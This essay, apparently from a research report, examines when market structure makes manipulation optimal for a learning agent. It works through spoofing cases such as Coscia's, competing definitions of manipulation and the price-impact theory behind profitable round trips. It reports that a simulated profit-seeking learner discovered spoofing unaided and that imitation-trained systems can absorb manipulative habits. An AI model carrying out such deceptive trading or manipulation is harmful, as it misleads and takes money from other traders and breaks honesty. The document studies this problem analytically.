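# When an environment makes it optimal to manipulate other agents

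## The question and what counts as manipulation

Manipulation, broadly, is getting others to act in one's favour by misleading them. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have long studied it among people. AI safety researchers began studying it more recently, because a program that pursues a goal among people or other programs may do best by misleading them. Financial markets are a good place to study the problem because their rules are explicit, gains and losses are measured in money, and for some markets economists have worked out exactly when a trader can profit by deliberately moving the price.

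One common form is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. A trader who wants to sell posts a small offer slightly above the current price, then places large buy orders, hoping nobody will accept them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The trader sells to them and cancels the large orders.

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, did this by computer for about ten weeks in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the US federal appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, describes one round in copper futures (contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date). He offered five contracts at a quoted price of 32755, above the market, and placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. After the five contracts sold, he reversed the procedure, with a small bid at 32750 and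 sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts back, and the program cancelled the remaining orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and he made $1.4 million by repeating the process tens of thousands of times. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

Very little in this story depends on Coscia himself. He testified that he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and he hired a programmer to make use of that. Any other trader could have noticed the same pattern in the market, and a program instructed only to make money could have learned it. Which features of a setting make misleading others the best way for an agent to achieve its goal? And can we use those features to predict, before any training,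 that a capable agent will learn to mislead others?

The *structure* of an environment is whatever holds there no matter who acts: the possible actions, who observes what, how others respond, and how payoffs arise. In Coscia's market, a trader could cancel an order within milliseconds, everyone could see the orders but not who owned them, and other firms' algorithms reacted to order size. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) defines it as a map from states to actions, where a state combines the trader's current holding with the balance of buy and sell orders. An *optimizer* is any person, program or training process that searches for a policy that scores high on a given objective. Coscia was a slow optimizer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries actions and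 comes to favour those that bring reward, is also an optimizer.

### Available, optimal, learned

The claim that a market rewards manipulation can mean three things. Manipulation is *available* if the agent could gain by misleading others. It is *optimal* if the agent's best policy uses it, and *instrumentally* optimal if the policy uses it because it serves the agent's goal, not because the agent values manipulation for itself. It is *learned* if an actual learner finds it.

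An agent that can manipulate others may still do better not to. In a seminar talk, Cartea (2020) described a model of an investor who is selling a position and can place spoof buy orders to raise the proceeds, at the risk of a fine. As the expected fine grows, the investor spoofs less, and beyond some level the best policy contains no spoofing. The other traders are still as easy to fool, but the gain from fooling them no longer covers the expected fine. The agent's preferences also matter. In García Arenas's model, a trader who strongly dislikes holding stock manipulates in fewer situations than one who can tolerate it.

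An agent can also fail to learn a manipulation that is optimal. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the usual reasons: too little data, too little training, a model too small for the task, or a search that stops at a good but not optimal policy. But in *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a simple profit-seeking learner into a simulated stock market, and it learned to spoof on its own.

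The three claims mostly rise in strength, with one exception. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to imitate human text may pick up manipulative habits from the text, whether or not they serve any objective. The system can therefore learn to manipulate even when manipulation isn't optimal. This could not be predicted from the environment's structure, because the cause lies in the training data.

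### Orders, spreads and price impact

Many exchanges use an *order book*, a public list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Each entry is a *limit order*, a binding offer to trade a given quantity at a given price. It stands until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A *market order* trades immediately at the best price on the list. If the highest bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02, the *spread* is the two cents between them. A *market maker*, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, hopes to buy at $10.00, sell at $10.02 and keep the difference.

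A market maker risks losing money to *informed traders*, who know something about the asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. *Uninformed traders* buy or sell for other reasons, such as a need for cash. Orders are typically anonymous, so the market maker cannot tell the two apart. It loses on average to informed traders and recovers the loss from uninformed traders through the spread. Fox, Glosten and Guan (2022), in *Spoofing and its Regulation*, regard this as the main reason the spread exists.

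*Price impact* is the change in price that a trade causes. Part of it is temporary. For example, a large buyer uses up the offers at $10.02 and pays $10.03 for the rest, and then new offers arrive at $10.02. The rest of the impact is permanent, because other traders see the heavy buying, suspect that the buyer knew something, and raise their quotes. *Liquidity* is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price, and a *thin* market has little of it.

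A purchase can move a stock's price more than a sale does. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, reason that a need for cash can force people to sell at a bad moment, while buyers can usually choose their time. A purchase is therefore more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, except in periods when uninformed buyers cluster together, so it moves the price further. This asymmetry may let an uninformed trader push the price up by buying, then sell at a profit.

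Orders that never trade can move prices in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite empirical studies in which other participants react to a large sell order at or above the best offer as if bad news had come in. These participants believe the order's anonymous owner may know something, and spoofing exploits that belief.

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas) distinguishes manipulation by trades (buying or selling to move the price), by quotes (posting orders for the impression they make) and by false information (such as spreading a rumour). A manipulator can also change the asset itself, as when a manager bets against the company's shares and then shuts a profitable factory. This last kind is unusual because the price drop is justified, and any deception concerns only the manager's motives. A trading program is normally limited to trades and quotes,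 because it has neither an audience for rumours nor control of a factory.

### A definition and four rivals

A workable general definition is that an agent manipulates when it gains by changing another agent's beliefs or actions through signals that misrepresent its own information or intentions. A signal can be an action as well as a statement, and it can misrepresent without being false. Fox and colleagues describe a spoofer's order as a promise to trade a certain number of shares at a certain price until the owner cancels. This is literally true, but others reasonably take it to mean that the owner would like somebody to accept. Carroll and colleagues give an everyday example in which one person keeps another off a plane by mentioning recent crashes that really happened.

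To state the definition in terms of probability, let θ be what the sender really knows and intends, and let *m* be the signal. A receiver who has learned how such signals usually come about assigns θ a probability of P(θ) before the signal and P(θ | *m*) after it. The signal misrepresents if P(θ | *m*) < P(θ), that is, if it leaves the receiver less confident in the truth. The sender manipulates if the signal misrepresents and the sender does better against a receiver who responds to *m* than against one who knows θ. This definition leaves out some conduct that many people would call manipulative. For example, a video service might keep a viewer watching a long series by playing on the feeling that they have already put so much time into it, which exploits a weakness without misrepresenting anything.

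**The round-trip test.** Financial economists often use a narrower notion that involves no deception. A *round trip* is a series of trades that ends with the same holding it began with. Write *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for the quantities bought at each step, with sales as negative numbers, and *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for the prices paid, including whatever effect the trader's own earlier trades have had. A price manipulation is then a plan with

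*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = 0 and E[*x*₁*p*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*p*ₙ] < 0,

so that the expected total cost is negative and the trader comes out ahead. The trader must have no private information and the price no drift of its own, or else every lucky or well-informed investor would qualify. Nobody's beliefs appear in these two lines. That is why economists could prove a theorem about which kinds of price impact rule such plans out.

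In a 2010 statute, the US Congress defined spoofing as placing a bid or an offer with "the intent to cancel" it before it trades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, interpreted the phrase in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Under that interpretation, spoofing requires more than recklessness, but it does not require proof of an intent to manipulate. A single order can break the law. Cancelling an order in good faith is lawful, and an order that was partially filled can still be spoofing.

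Whether an order counts as spoofing thus depends entirely on what the trader intended when placing it. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court inferred his intent largely from the design of his program, which withdrew the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as one of them began to fill, or once the small orders had traded. It also upheld his conviction for commodities fraud, and in August 2025 it again held that spoofing is fraud. In that case, the judges rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their spoof orders misrepresented no essential element of the bargain, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

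Other jurisdictions rely less on intent. In a British civil case, according to an article in the National Law Review, the regulator need only show that the order gave a false or misleading impression, regardless of the trader's intent. The difference matters for machine learning because, as Byrd suggests, a trading agent that happens to learn spoofing, without any human intending it, may not violate the American rule as the regulator interprets it.

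**The action sequence.** Another approach ignores mental states and looks at the order of the trader's actions. Cartea and colleagues treat a large limit order as spoofing if a limit order on the opposite side of the book follows at the next step. Byrd gives an example of eight actions that look like a spoof in this order: a purchase, three bids just under the best price, a sale, and three cancellations. If the sale comes early and the purchase late, the same eight actions no longer look suspicious. Each step is also blameless by itself, as Fox and colleagues stress, so banning particular actions would achieve nothing.

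A definition based only on the sequence of orders also covers honest traders who change their minds and market makers who routinely quote on both sides. García Arenas narrows it by requiring that the large order run against the trader's objective and the next order run with it. This brings intention back into the definition, but harmlessly, because in the model the objective can be inferred from the trader's holdings. Someone with too much stock, for example, wants to sell. The European Union's markets regulator also combines pattern and purpose. Its definition, quoted in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024), describes several orders on one side of the book, placed for the purpose of trading on the other.

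Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single definition of manipulation will work for AI systems, and they describe a space of possible definitions along four axes.

The first is *incentives*. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has little incentive to change people if it has no real power over them, and it has more chances to change them if it optimizes over a long horizon, since no recommender can addict a user in one step. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may never act on it, and a randomly initialized system could in principle manipulate people by chance.

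The *intent* criterion is meant to separate accident from habit. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. In one formal version they discuss, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and could expect, by its own model of the world, to do no better with any of them. Checking this requires access to the agent's world model and goals, which in many modern systems are hard to extract from the network. Without the intent criterion, though, a learner that tries a manipulative action once while exploring at random would count as a manipulator.

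*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where people know about the influence and agree to it, and from coercion, where they know about it but do not agree. It is hard to say exactly what people must be unaware of. It might be the system's existence, its training, or how it makes decisions, and hardly anyone understands how a large recommender makes decisions.

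Finally, *harm* needs a baseline. People change anyway, often for the better, so some researchers compare them with how they would have changed without the system rather than with their former selves. Carroll and colleagues reply that this hides a value judgement, because without the system a person might have drifted into views that others deplore. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also seems benign, such as changing the default on an organ-donor form.

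### Hard cases

The definitions classify Coscia's case the same way, but they differ on a poker bluff, honest persuasion, an informed trader who hides a large order, and a spoof order whose owner would be glad to see it filled.

| Definition | Hidden large order | Poker bluff | Honest persuasion | Spoof with a welcome fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation for gain | No, or barely | Yes | No | Yes |
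| Round-trip profit | No | Does not apply | No | Only if effects on fills count |
| US spoofing statute | No | Does not apply | No | Doubtful |
| Action sequence | No | Does not apply | No | Yes |
| Four axes of Carroll and colleagues | Covert, harm disputable | Covert, but with consent | Open | Covert, harm likely |

Incentive and intent are present in every column, so on the four axes covertness and harm have to do all the sorting.

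An informed trader who wants a hundred thousand shares will usually buy them in small pieces, or use an *iceberg order*, which displays only part of its true size. This is secretive, and whoever sells to the trader will regret it, but the trader does want to buy each piece. The Seventh Circuit distinguished iceberg orders from Coscia's on the ground that traders design them to execute. Definitions based on effects also exclude this kind of trading. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) reports one from Kyle and Viswanathan, under which a manipulative strategy must make prices less accurate and markets less liquid. Hidden informed buying may hurt liquidity, but it pushes the price towards the asset's true value.

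Under the probability formula, the answer depends on how other informed traders behave. If they all split their orders, a small order neither reveals nor misrepresents anything. If some openly place large orders, a small order makes an informed trader look slightly less likely to be informed, so the formula counts it as slightly manipulative. It seems right to treat this as a matter of degree. A buyer who first sold a few shares conspicuously to pass for a seller would clearly be manipulating others.

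A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand misrepresents that hand for gain, so the bluff is manipulation under the general definition. The rules allow it and everyone at the table has agreed to play, which is a reason not to blame the player, but the bluff still works by misrepresenting the hand. Experienced opponents know roughly how often a big bet is a bluff, so their beliefs are right on average over many hands, even though each bluff misleads them. The same can happen in markets. If the law allowed spoofing, Fox and colleagues argue, traders would come to expect it occasionally, market makers would widen their spreads, and a large order would become a less reliable signal. Some large orders would still come from informed traders, so large orders would still carry some information and spoofers would still have something to imitate.

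An investor might buy shares, publish a sound and complete analysis of why they are underpriced, and sell after the price rises. The investor profits by changing other people's beliefs, but readers end up closer to the truth and know that someone is trying to convince them. Some researchers would classify all intentional influence as manipulative, regardless of harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, since its purpose is to change what students believe. The investor's conduct looks more like manipulation if they publish only the favourable half of the analysis. Readers will then infer that there was nothing on the other side, even if every sentence is true.

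The welcome fill is the most technical of the four cases and the most relevant to learning agents. A market maker with too much stock posts a large buy order so that the book looks full of demand. It can benefit whether or not the order is filled. If nobody accepts the order, buyers arrive and take some of the surplus. If somebody does, the market maker buys another share at the low side of the spread and can probably resell it quickly at the high side because of the apparent demand. In their 2023 version, Cartea and colleagues called all of this spoofing and noted that some spoof orders are meant to be filled. García Arenas later reserved the term for cases where the trader prefers no fill, and called the wider class quote-based manipulation.

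Such an order is hard to classify under the American statute. Coscia also argued that his orders were real and tradeable, but the argument failed because he had built his program to avoid fills. An agent that is content with a fill leaves no such evidence and arguably has no such intent. A round-trip test written purely in terms of prices would miss this strategy, because the trader earns the spread by changing how likely its orders are to trade, perhaps without moving the price at all. The general definition covers the case more easily, since the large order signals strong demand when its owner mainly wants to sell.

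### Which definition suits prediction

A forecast made before training can use only what exists before training. Intent is therefore a poor criterion, because there is no agent yet whose intentions one could examine. Harm depends on a choice of baseline that the environment does not supply. Of the four axes, incentives come closest to being identifiable in advance, though Carroll and colleagues warn that identifying them requires examining the whole training setup, not only the objective.

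Defining manipulation by a sequence of actions works better than defining it by intent, because given a model of the order book and an objective, one can compute the best policy and check whether it contains that sequence. But this definition covers only tricks that someone has already described, and a capable optimizer may find others. The general definition covers those too, but applying it requires a model of how the other agents form their beliefs, which is usually the part of the environment's structure that outsiders know least about.

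The round-trip test is the easiest to use because it needs only the rule by which trades move prices, and it can be applied before any agent has traded. It does not cover false information, quotes, or gains on anything the trader holds outside the round trip. It also shows only whether manipulation is available. A profitable round trip may still be too risky, or too likely to draw a fine, to be part of any agent's best policy. Coscia's method can still be profitable in a market that passes the test, because he moved prices with orders that almost never traded.

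## Price impact and profitable round trips

A trader who buys heavily pushes the price up, so on paper the shares are worth more than the trader paid. But the trader has to sell to collect the gain, and selling pushes the price back down. This is the main reason to doubt that anyone can manipulate a price by trading alone, though it assumes that the sales exactly reverse the purchases' effect on the price.

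In the simplest case impact is permanent, linear and symmetric. Buying *x* units raises the price by λ*x* for good, and selling *x* units lowers it by the same amount. Suppose each trade executes midway between the price before it and the price after it. Let *p*₀ be the starting price and *X*ₖ the trader's net purchases after *k* trades. Trade *k* then takes place at *p*₀ + λ*X*ₖ₋₁ + λ*x*ₖ/2, and its cost over and above the starting price is

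*x*ₖ(λ*X*ₖ₋₁ + λ*x*ₖ/2) = (λ/2)(*X*ₖ² − *X*ₖ₋₁²).

When we add up these costs, everything cancels except (λ/2)*X*ₙ², and *X*ₙ is zero on a round trip. So every round trip breaks even exactly, whatever the number, size and order of the trades, even if the trader buys slowly and sells fast.

The midway rule is a favorable assumption for the trader. If each trade instead executes at the price after its own impact, a round trip always loses (λ/2)(*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²), plus fees.

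### A worked example

Suppose a trader buys four units one at a time, starting from a price of 100, and each purchase raises the price by 1. Under the midway rule, the units cost 100.5, 101.5, 102.5 and 103.5, a total of 408, and the price rises to 104. The trader then sells all four at once. The trader's profit or loss depends on how far that sale moves the price.

| How sales move the price | Price after the sale | Price received per unit | Proceeds | Gain |
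|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 per unit, like purchases | 100 | 102 | 408 | 0 |
| By half as much as purchases | 102 | 103 | 412 | 4 |
| By the square root of the trade's size, like purchases | 102 | 103 | 412 | 4 |

In the last row, purchases and sales follow the same rule. A single unit moves the price by √1 = 1, but a block of four moves it by only √4 = 2, so a trader can profit by buying in small pieces and selling in one large block.

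The trader has bought four units and sold four, so with a gain of 4 the round trip remains profitable at any fee below 0.5 per unit traded. With a hundred units instead of four, the gain is 2,500 if sales have half the impact of purchases and 4,500 under the square-root rule, so the fee would have to reach 12.5 or 22.5 per unit, respectively, to cancel it. The gain grows roughly with the square of the quantity, while the total fee grows only in proportion to it, so under these rules a fee only sets a minimum size for profitable manipulation.

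### Why permanent impact has to be linear

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) identified which price-impact rules prevent profitable round trips. Their model has a trader with no private information who has studied how prices react to volume and can place market orders of any size over a series of trading periods. Other people's orders and news also move the price randomly, with an average effect of zero. Competing liquidity providers set the prices, and they see the total volume in each period but cannot tell how much came from the trader.

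A trade of size *q* has an immediate effect *P*(*q*) on the price at which it executes and a permanent effect *U*(*q*) on later prices. The difference between them is the temporary impact. Huberman and Stanzl proved that if both functions stay the same over time, other traders' orders are normally distributed, and there are enough trading periods, price manipulation is impossible only if *U* is linear. Temporary impact is much less constrained. A linear *U* rules out manipulation whenever *P* is symmetric between purchases and sales and at least half as large as *U*. The midway rule, *P* = *U*/2, is the borderline case.

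The proof constructs a profitable round trip for each way in which *U* could fail to be linear. Suppose first that purchases move the price more than sales of the same size. The trader buys *q* units in each of *m* periods and sells *q* units in each of the next *m*. The expected profit is

(*m*²/2) *q* [*U*(*q*) + *U*(−*q*)] − (a term proportional to *m*) − fixed fees.

Because *U*(−*q*) is negative, the bracket is zero if impact is symmetric and positive if purchases move the price more than sales do. The *m*² appears because each purchase raises the price at which the trader later sells every unit. The spread and other temporary costs arise once per trade, so they grow only in proportion to *m*, and a positive first term exceeds them once *m* is large enough. If sales move the price more, the trader sells first and buys back later.

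In the worked example, if sales have half the impact of purchases but each single-unit trade executes at the price after its own impact, a round trip is profitable only above three units. Two units lose 0.5, three break even, and four gain 1.

A similar construction shows that price impact must be linear in trade size to rule out profitable round trips. If one purchase of *q* units moves the price less than *q* purchases of one unit, the trader can profit by buying one unit at a time and selling in blocks. If it moves the price more, the trader does the reverse.

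A profitable round trip might still be too risky to attempt. Huberman and Stanzl addressed this with the *quasi-arbitrage*, a sequence of ever larger round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, both in absolute terms and relative to its standard deviation. Under mild assumptions about how volatility behaves as trading becomes more frequent, a quasi-arbitrage exists whenever price impact is nonlinear and purchases move the price at least as much as sales do. Even a cautious trader would then want to manipulate. Such a trader has no best policy, because a larger round trip always beats a smaller one. In practice, limited funds and position limits restrict how large the round trip can be.

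### Impact that fades

In most markets part of the impact fades over minutes or hours. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, asked how the shape of impact and the speed of its decay must fit together if no round trip is to make money on average. The price at time *t* in this model is

*S*ₜ = *S*₀ + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*v*ₛ) *G*(*t* − *s*) d*s* + noise,

where *v*ₛ is the rate at which the trader buys at time *s*, *f* gives the push that buying at this rate exerts on the price, and *G*(τ) determines how much of the push remains after a time τ.

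Modellers often let impact decay exponentially, but Gatheral showed that exponential decay is compatible only with a linear *f*. Over a period much shorter than the decay time, impact barely decays, so it is effectively permanent and Huberman and Stanzl's strategies work again. Schneider and Lillo (2017) report in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* that Gatheral and two colleagues later extended the result to every *G* that stays finite at τ = 0. A nonlinear *f* in this model therefore requires impact that mostly disappears almost immediately.

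The power laws *f*(*v*) = *v*ᵟ and *G*(τ) = τ⁻ᵞ, with γ between 0 and 1, have this property. Gatheral derived several inequalities that must hold in such cases to rule out profitable round trips, including γ + δ ≥ 1. To see why this one is needed, suppose a trader buys one unit at a steady rate over an hour, then sells it in a burst that lasts a small fraction ε of an hour. When the buying ends, the price has risen by 2 − γ times the average premium the trader paid over the starting price. The burst pushes the price back down, at a cost proportional to ε¹⁻ᵞ⁻ᵟ. If γ + δ is below 1, this cost approaches zero as the burst gets shorter, so the trader can sell close to the peak price and make a profit. If γ and δ are both one half, the burst costs as much as the premium on the purchase, however short it is, and the trader loses half the premium.

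We can't tell whether manipulation is possible just from knowing that impact grows with the square root of the trading rate. We also need to know how fast impact decays, and satisfying Gatheral's inequalities does not always rule manipulation out. Schneider and Lillo cite later work that found profitable round trips in power-law models that satisfy all of the inequalities.

### Purchases and sales

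Purchases could continue to move the price more than sales do for the reason Allen and Gorton give, which is that forced sales are common and purchases more often come from informed traders. Suppose there are two sales for every purchase. A market maker who wants the price to be right on average should then move it twice as far after a purchase as after a sale. If buys and sells arrived equally often, this asymmetry would make the price climb for no reason, and the market maker would probably notice. With the usual mix of orders, the price doesn't drift, so the market maker sees nothing wrong.

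A manipulator changes the mix of purchases and sales by selling only as often as it buys. The second row of the table shows this case, in which four purchases and four sales leave the price 2 above where it started, although nobody has learned anything about the asset. A market maker who suspected manipulation would infer less from each purchase. Allen and Gorton also present a model in which the specialist, the exchange's designated market maker, allows for this possibility.

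The evidence on the direction of the asymmetry is mixed. Huberman and Stanzl list several studies in which large purchases moved prices more than large sales, and two that found the opposite in some markets. In principle a trader could exploit either asymmetry, but Huberman and Stanzl suspect that the studies were wrong to treat impact as constant over time. To use the asymmetry, a trader would have to know its direction in a particular market and be right about it for the whole round trip.

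### Large orders and small ones

Measured impact is also far from linear in size. Traders usually split a large order, or *metaorder*, into many small trades and work through them over minutes to days. The price then moves roughly with the square root of the total. Lemhadri (2018), in *Market impact in a latent order book*, gives the usual formula as

*I*(*Q*) = *Y* σ √(*Q*/*V*),

where *Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* the average daily volume, σ the daily volatility and *Y* a constant near 1. If a stock typically moves by 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves it by about 0.2%, and an order four times as large by about 0.4%.

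Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2015), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, report that the square-root law holds for stocks, futures, options and Bitcoin in the US, Europe and Asia between 1995 and 2014. *Trading with Concave Price Impact and Impact Decay* fits models to metaorders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management, and the best power law is close to a square root whether impact fades quickly or slowly. Bouchaud, in *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, calls the law surprising because Albert Kyle's classic 1985 model of informed trading predicts linear impact.

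The square-root law describes whole metaorders, so these markets may be less open to the trick in the last row of the table than they first appear. In the example, four single purchases moved the price by 4, as if four unrelated people had each bought one unit. If the market treats the four purchases as a single metaorder, they move the price by only 2.

Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, turned this idea into a model. The impact of the next unit is *f*(|*z*|), where *z* is the trader's net purchases so far and *f* is a decreasing function. Guéant argues that when somebody starts to buy, others expect more buying and bring more shares to the market, so later purchases meet more supply. The price is then *S*₀ + *F*(*z*), where *F* adds up the impact of all the units so far. Because the price depends only on the trader's net position, selling takes it back down the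 same curve. With *F*(*z*) = √*z* and a starting price of 100, buying four units continuously costs 405.33, and selling them brings in the same amount.

Permanent impact can therefore be nonlinear without any profitable round trip. This is consistent with Huberman and Stanzl, who assumed that past trades do not change the impact of the next one. But Guéant's result depends on the market recognising which trades belong together, and orders are usually anonymous. Suppose a buyer could space four purchases so far apart that everyone took each for a new order, but the price rises still lasted. If the buyer could then sell the whole holding as one order, the round trip would again gain 4. Traders in Guéant's model cannot reset the count this way, but real traders might be able to.

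Donier and colleagues use no count. They assume a large population of people who each have a price at which they would trade, most of whom have not yet posted an order. Few of these hidden orders lie close to the current price, because those trades have already happened, and the number at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current one. Raising the price by *y* then means buying from every seller in that range. The total quantity is the area of a triangle, *Q* = *Ly*²/2 for a market with liquidity *L*, so *y* = √(2*Q*/*L*).

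This picture also explains why a quick reversal loses money. Fast buying pushes the price up to a level where hardly any buyers are waiting yet, so the price falls quickly when the trader starts to sell. Suppose a trader buys for an hour at ten times the market's normal trading rate and then sells at the same rate. After about three minutes of selling, the price is back where it began, and the trader still holds 95% of the shares. If the trader buys and sells at a very low rate instead, the price takes twenty minutes to return, which is still early enough that the round trip loses money. Donier and colleagues proved that in their model no round trip makes money on average, whatever the trading schedule.

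Itkin (2026), in *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact*, obtained a similar guarantee from a different mechanism. When a large order displaces the price, other traders step in against it, and the price responds only to what is left. Let *D* be the displacement, *L* the depth of the visible market, *q* the trader's buying rate and *c* the rate at which the others trade against it, so that *L* d*D*/d*t* = *q* − *c*. If we multiply by *D* and integrate over the round trip, we get

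∫ *qD* d*t* = *LD*²/2 + ∫ *cD* d*t*,

where the *D* in the middle term is the displacement left at the end. The left side is what the trader pays because of its own impact. Neither term on the right can be negative, because the others sell when the price is too high and buy when it is too low. The result holds however complicated the market's memory of past trades may be. Itkin measures costs in the logarithm of the price, which for small moves is nearly the same as measuring them in money.

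The calculation assumes that *L* is constant. If depth changes, the right side has an extra term, −½ ∫ (d*L*/d*t*) *D*² d*t*. This term is negative when the market becomes deeper while the price is still displaced, and it can outweigh the other two terms.

### Liquidity that changes with time

Huberman and Stanzl give a minimal three-period example. In the first two periods, each unit bought raises the price by 1, and in the third, trades do not move the price. If the price starts at 10, the trader can buy one unit at 11 and another at 12, then sell both at 12, for a profit of 1. Buying *q* units each time instead of one gives a profit of *q*².

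This can work even if the third period is not perfectly liquid. If all impact is linear and permanent, and each trade executes at the price after its own impact, a three-period market rules out profitable round trips only if impact per unit in the third period is at least a quarter of that in the second. For longer sequences, Huberman and Stanzl extended the condition to a test of a matrix built from the impact coefficients, which a computer can check quickly. Roughly, liquidity must not rise too fast. Falling liquidity is harmless because a trader who pushes the price in a liquid period has to reverse the trade in a less liquid one, where it moves the price further.

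In Kyle's model, price impact per unit traded is almost constant over time, and the model passes the test. Huberman and Stanzl disproved Fischer Black's conjecture that uninformed traders could profit in the model by pretending to be informed.

Liquidity rises predictably in some markets. Lemhadri's example is the euro-dollar market, where people trade around the clock but less heavily during Tokyo hours. A manipulator could buy euros then, when each purchase moves the price a lot, and sell them when London and New York are busy. If sales in London move the price half as much as purchases in Tokyo, the manipulator earns the 412 shown in the table's second row, even though purchases and sales have equal impact at any given hour.

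Lemhadri reproduced this by extending an order book model that Donier and colleagues had proved safe. The only change needed was to let people withdraw their intended orders more often in Asian hours than in New York hours. With that change, buying steadily before New York opened and then selling at the same rate made money. *Optimal execution and price manipulations in time-varying limit order books* (2012) also finds that an order book whose depth varies over time may allow price manipulation, and derives conditions that exclude it.

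A real currency trader would have difficulty keeping the price up until London opens. If most of the impact of the Tokyo purchases fades within an hour, little of the price increase will remain when the trader sells. The trader also bears the risk of holding a large position overnight, and anyone else who knows the pattern can sell at the artificially high price first.

Varying liquidity does not always make round trips profitable. In *Optimal trade execution in an order book model with stochastic liquidity parameters* (2020), liquidity varies randomly, and no round trip is profitable if the price starts at its undisturbed level. If earlier trading has displaced the price, profitable round trips usually exist, because the trader can trade on the expected recovery. This profit comes from forecasting, since the price would have recovered anyway.

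### Two assets at once

Buying one asset can also move the price of another. A trader may then find a profitable round trip that uses both assets, even if neither allows one by itself.

In Huberman and Stanzl's example, buying a share of A raises the price of A by $1 and the price of B by 50 cents. Buying a share of B raises the price of B by $1 and doesn't affect A. Sales have the opposite effects. The trader buys three shares of B and then eight of A, then sells the shares of B and then those of A. The trade in B earns $9, because the purchases of A raised the price of B by $4 while the trader held it. The trade in A loses $8, so the total profit is $1.

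The numbers three and eight are large enough to make the round trip profitable. If we plot the holding of A against the holding of B, the four steps trace a rectangle. Before execution costs, the trader earns the difference between the two cross-effects times the rectangle's area, or 0.5 × 3 × 8 = $12. Each trade executes at the price that results from it, which costs $0.50 more per share than the midway rule, or $11 over the trader's 22 one-share trades. A smaller rectangle, such as two by two, would not cover its costs.

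If trading A moved B's price as much as trading B moves A's, the $12 profit would disappear, whatever the shape of the path. Huberman and Stanzl proved that this symmetry is necessary to rule out such profits when impact is permanent and constant over time. Schneider and Lillo extended the result to impact that fades, provided that *G* stays finite. The cross-effects must also be linear and not too large. With permanent linear impact, neither may exceed the geometric mean of the effects that trading each asset has on its own price.

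Schneider and Lillo then tested the symmetry on Italian government bonds traded on MOT, an electronic platform. These bonds differ mainly in coupon and maturity, so investors regard many of them as near substitutes, and a trade in one quickly moves the quotes for the others. For some pairs, the two cross-effects differed by a statistically significant amount, but the bid-ask spread was larger than the possible profit from a simple strategy.

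Manipulation is unprofitable in these bonds even though the theoretical condition for safety fails. But the margin depends on how the trader places orders. A trader who uses only market orders pays half the spread on each trade, while one whose limit orders are filled earns it. Schneider and Lillo note that other researchers ignore the spread, reasoning that a sophisticated strategy earns it about as often as it pays it. A capable optimizer would look for such a strategy.

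### Repetition

When a trader profits from a round trip, whoever took the other side loses money. In the worked example, the liquidity providers lose 4 by selling four units for 408 and buying them back for 412. The price is then 102, and the trader can start again. Each repetition earns the trader another 4 and raises the price by another 2, without any news about the asset. Lemhadri points out that over many repetitions, a profit that was only positive on average becomes almost certain. But the liquidity providers would eventually notice that they kept losing in the same way and change their prices.

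This is a good argument against permanent money machines. Donier and colleagues consider it highly implausible that anyone will ever build one, though they concede that nobody has proved it impossible. The argument also gives a reason to distrust impact rules estimated from data. Huberman and Stanzl looked at three published models and found that price manipulation would be feasible in all of them, given the published estimates and reasonable transaction costs. It seems more likely that the models were too simple than that traders had overlooked easy profits in all three cases.

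The argument is weaker against small or occasional gains. Huberman and Stanzl allow for what they call *weakly viable* markets, where some manipulation pays but only up to a limit. They cite a 1992 model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale in which uninformed traders manipulate profitably in equilibrium. Manipulation remains possible in that model because the traders can trade only a limited volume.

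Repetition also makes no difference if the other side cannot adapt. In a simulated market, the impact rule may be fixed in the code, and in 2026 researchers trained a trading agent under a concave impact rule. The same problem arises when a trading program plans its orders with an estimated impact model. If the model mistakenly allows a profitable round trip, the program will plan to make it, whether or not it would make money in the real market. Donier and colleagues warn that this makes portfolio algorithms unstable.

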